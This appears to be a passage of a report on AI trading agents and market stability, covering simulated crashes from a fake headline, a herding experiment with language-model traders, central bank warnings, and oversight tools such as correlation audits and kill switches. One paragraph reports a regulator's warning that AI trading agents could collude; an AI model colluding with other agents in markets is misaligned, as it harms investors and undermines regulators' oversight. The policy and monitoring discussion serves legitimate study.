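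The test was severe, since real investors rarely read eight comments that all agree, repeated in every round with an instruction attached. It also had only three runs per setting and no traders who knew better and could profit from correcting the price. In a real market, someone with cash and a different source of information would have a strong reason to buy. The result is best read as an example of what can go wrong when no such buyer steps in.

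In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a fake headline caused a crash, defined as a fall of at least 5% within the hour, in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more, the market crashed in every run. A broker watching the market with 100 agents would have seen little sign that doubling their number would make a crash almost certain. The simulated market resembled that of a thinly traded share, so a crash in a busier market would need many more agents.

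### The Federal Reserve's experiment on herding

Some evidence suggests that AI agents could make markets calmer. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory trading experiment, using language models in place of the original 32 financial professionals.

In the experiment, a share is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier trades. Before learning the signal, the trader decides what to do if it is good and what to do if it is bad. One trader at a time then gets to trade, and a market maker adjusts the price. Hansen and Lee define herding as a trader's choice to ignore the signal and trade the way the market has been going.

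In a second version of the game, there is only a 15% chance that the share's value has changed. Informed traders know when it has, but the market maker doesn't, so it adjusts the price too slowly. Earlier trades then contain information that the price doesn't yet reflect, and following them can be the most profitable choice.

The table gives the results from Hansen and Lee's 2026 update. The AI columns average four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

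| Version and behaviour | People | AI agents | AI agents told how to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| News certain: followed their own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | not given |
| News certain: herded | 4.9% | 0% | not given |
| News uncertain: followed their own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| News uncertain: herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

With ordinary instructions, the AI agents never herded. They ignored their signals in 9.4% of decisions in the first version, and when they did, they traded against the trend. Hansen and Lee suggest that there could therefore be fewer price bubbles if people relied more on AI advice.

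However, part of the agents' independence was a mistake. In one session, the price had reached 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a bad signal made the share worth 30 and chose to sell. Given the earlier trades, the share was worth 83 even with a bad signal, so buying was the better choice. In the second version, herding would have been profitable in more than a third of decisions, but the agents never did it.

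When the agents received guidance on making the best decisions, they herded more often, in almost half of their decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. Financial firms would probably give their agents similar guidance because it makes them more money. However, the first draft of the study found that agents with this guidance were still reluctant to herd, so the outcome may depend on details of the prompt.

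The models also reacted to labels that should not have mattered. When Hansen and Lee called a good signal green and a bad one red, the models made sensible decisions 98.5% of the time. Swapping the colours reduced that to 50.8%, and a quarter of the decisions were plain errors. All four models are now old, and newer ones might do better or behave quite differently.

The larger difference from Ross and colleagues' work is that Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own signal, so agents that trusted their signals often made different trades. In the false-information market, the agents also trusted what they had read, but they had all read the same thing. Hansen and Lee say their study does not cover the danger of everyone using similar models.

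### What financial regulators have said

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole British financial system, expected the risks from AI to grow, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). In April, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told members of parliament that the Bank was running simulations of herding that could deepen a market fall. She disagreed with Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

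At a conference in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June, Breeden warned that AI agents responding in the same way to similar prompts could make a stressed market more volatile, and said more sophisticated rules might be necessary (The Next Web, 2026). *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (信報財經新聞, 2026) adds that the Bank of England is studying the question with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements.

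The committee returned to the subject in November. One member, Jonathan Hall, warned that AI trading agents could collude and could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's latest assessment considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information or deal with each other across firms (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

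Other authorities had raised similar concerns. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrated risk, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from many countries, warned in 2024 that widespread AI use could make firms' models more alike and their trades more correlated. Hansen and Lee cite that report and a 2024 International Monetary Fund report that listed herding among the most commonly named risks of generative AI in capital markets. A December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, cited by Ross and colleagues, said that similar AI systems could also make firms' behaviour harder to supervise.

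The 2024 warnings came before AI agents could do much trading on their own. The Federal Reserve's experiment supports only part of the authorities' case. It gives little reason to think that language models naturally imitate other traders, but it leaves open the concern about firms that rely on the same models and news.

### Disclosure, stress tests and monitoring

Ross and colleagues suggest that regulators could require firms to disclose which models they use. This would show how many firms depend on the same supplier or would be affected by the same faulty update. It would reveal less about how similarly the firms trade. In Ross and colleagues' tests, models from different companies were about as alike as models from the same company. The funds of 2007 also reached similar positions using separate models. A regulator would also need to know the firms' news sources, positions and borrowing.

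Better information about crowding could help the funds themselves. Khandani and Lo blamed some of the 2007 losses on funds generally not knowing how many others held similar positions, and expected the next episode to be milder because everyone now knew. They also described "sunshine" trades, in which an investor announces a large sale in advance to show that it needs the cash and has no bad news about the company. Buyers then demand a smaller discount. A fund close to failure may still prefer secrecy, because rivals who know it has to sell can sell first.

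Stress tests estimate how a firm would cope with a bad event, and the result depends on whether the test includes everyone else's reaction. In the forced-selling example, a regulator who tested each of the twenty funds alone would find that it lost about a quarter of its money after a 3% fall. Testing them together would show a loss of two-thirds. Tests of AI traders also need to give the agents the same false story, because the agents in Ross and colleagues' simulation behaved well when their news was vague but not false.

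To monitor correlation, auditors would give many firms' models the same scenarios and measure how similar the answers are. Ross and colleagues want these audits to accompany the usual tests of individual models, and their own use of 64 scenarios suggests that the audits could be inexpensive. But a high correlation can be harmless or even useful when the models are right. Chen also found that models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest, so a low correlation is only limited reassurance. Auditors would have to look at the scenarios in which the models were wrong, especially the unusual ones.

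### Trading halts, borrowing limits and variety

Breeden's team is also studying circuit breakers, which pause trading across a market, and kill switches that could stop a faulty AI model from trading (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026).

A trading pause gives investors with cash time to notice that a price has fallen for no good reason, but it doesn't reduce the sellers' debts. If no new buyers appear during the pause, the ten funds in the example still have to sell when trading resumes. A kill switch must stop an agent's new orders without selling its existing holdings, or it would add to the selling it was meant to prevent.

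A trading halt that depends on the overall level of the market would probably have done nothing at the start of the 2007 losses, because the S&P 500 rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday. Funds lost money because the shares they owned did worse than the ones they had sold short. The reversal on the Friday came without a halt.

Limits on borrowing reduce forced sales whatever the cause of the crowding. If the ten funds had leverage of four instead of eight, each would hold $40 of shares, lose $1.20 in the 3% fall and have to sell $3.60. Their combined sales would lower the price by 0.36% instead of 1.7%. Halving the leverage cuts the first round of forced sales by almost four-fifths, because each fund loses less and has to sell less for every dollar lost. But lower leverage also means the funds earn less in normal times, which is why funds like them borrowed so much before 2007.

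Ross and colleagues also suggest that models could be trained to behave differently from each other or given different information. They see a conflict of interest, because each firm wants the most capable model it can get, even if everyone would be safer with more variety. A firm that differs from the crowd can profit, though, if it has cash when the others have to sell. In the ten-fund example, an investor outside the crowd who bought after the last forced sale would gain about 2.9% if the price recovered only the part of the fall that the selling had caused.
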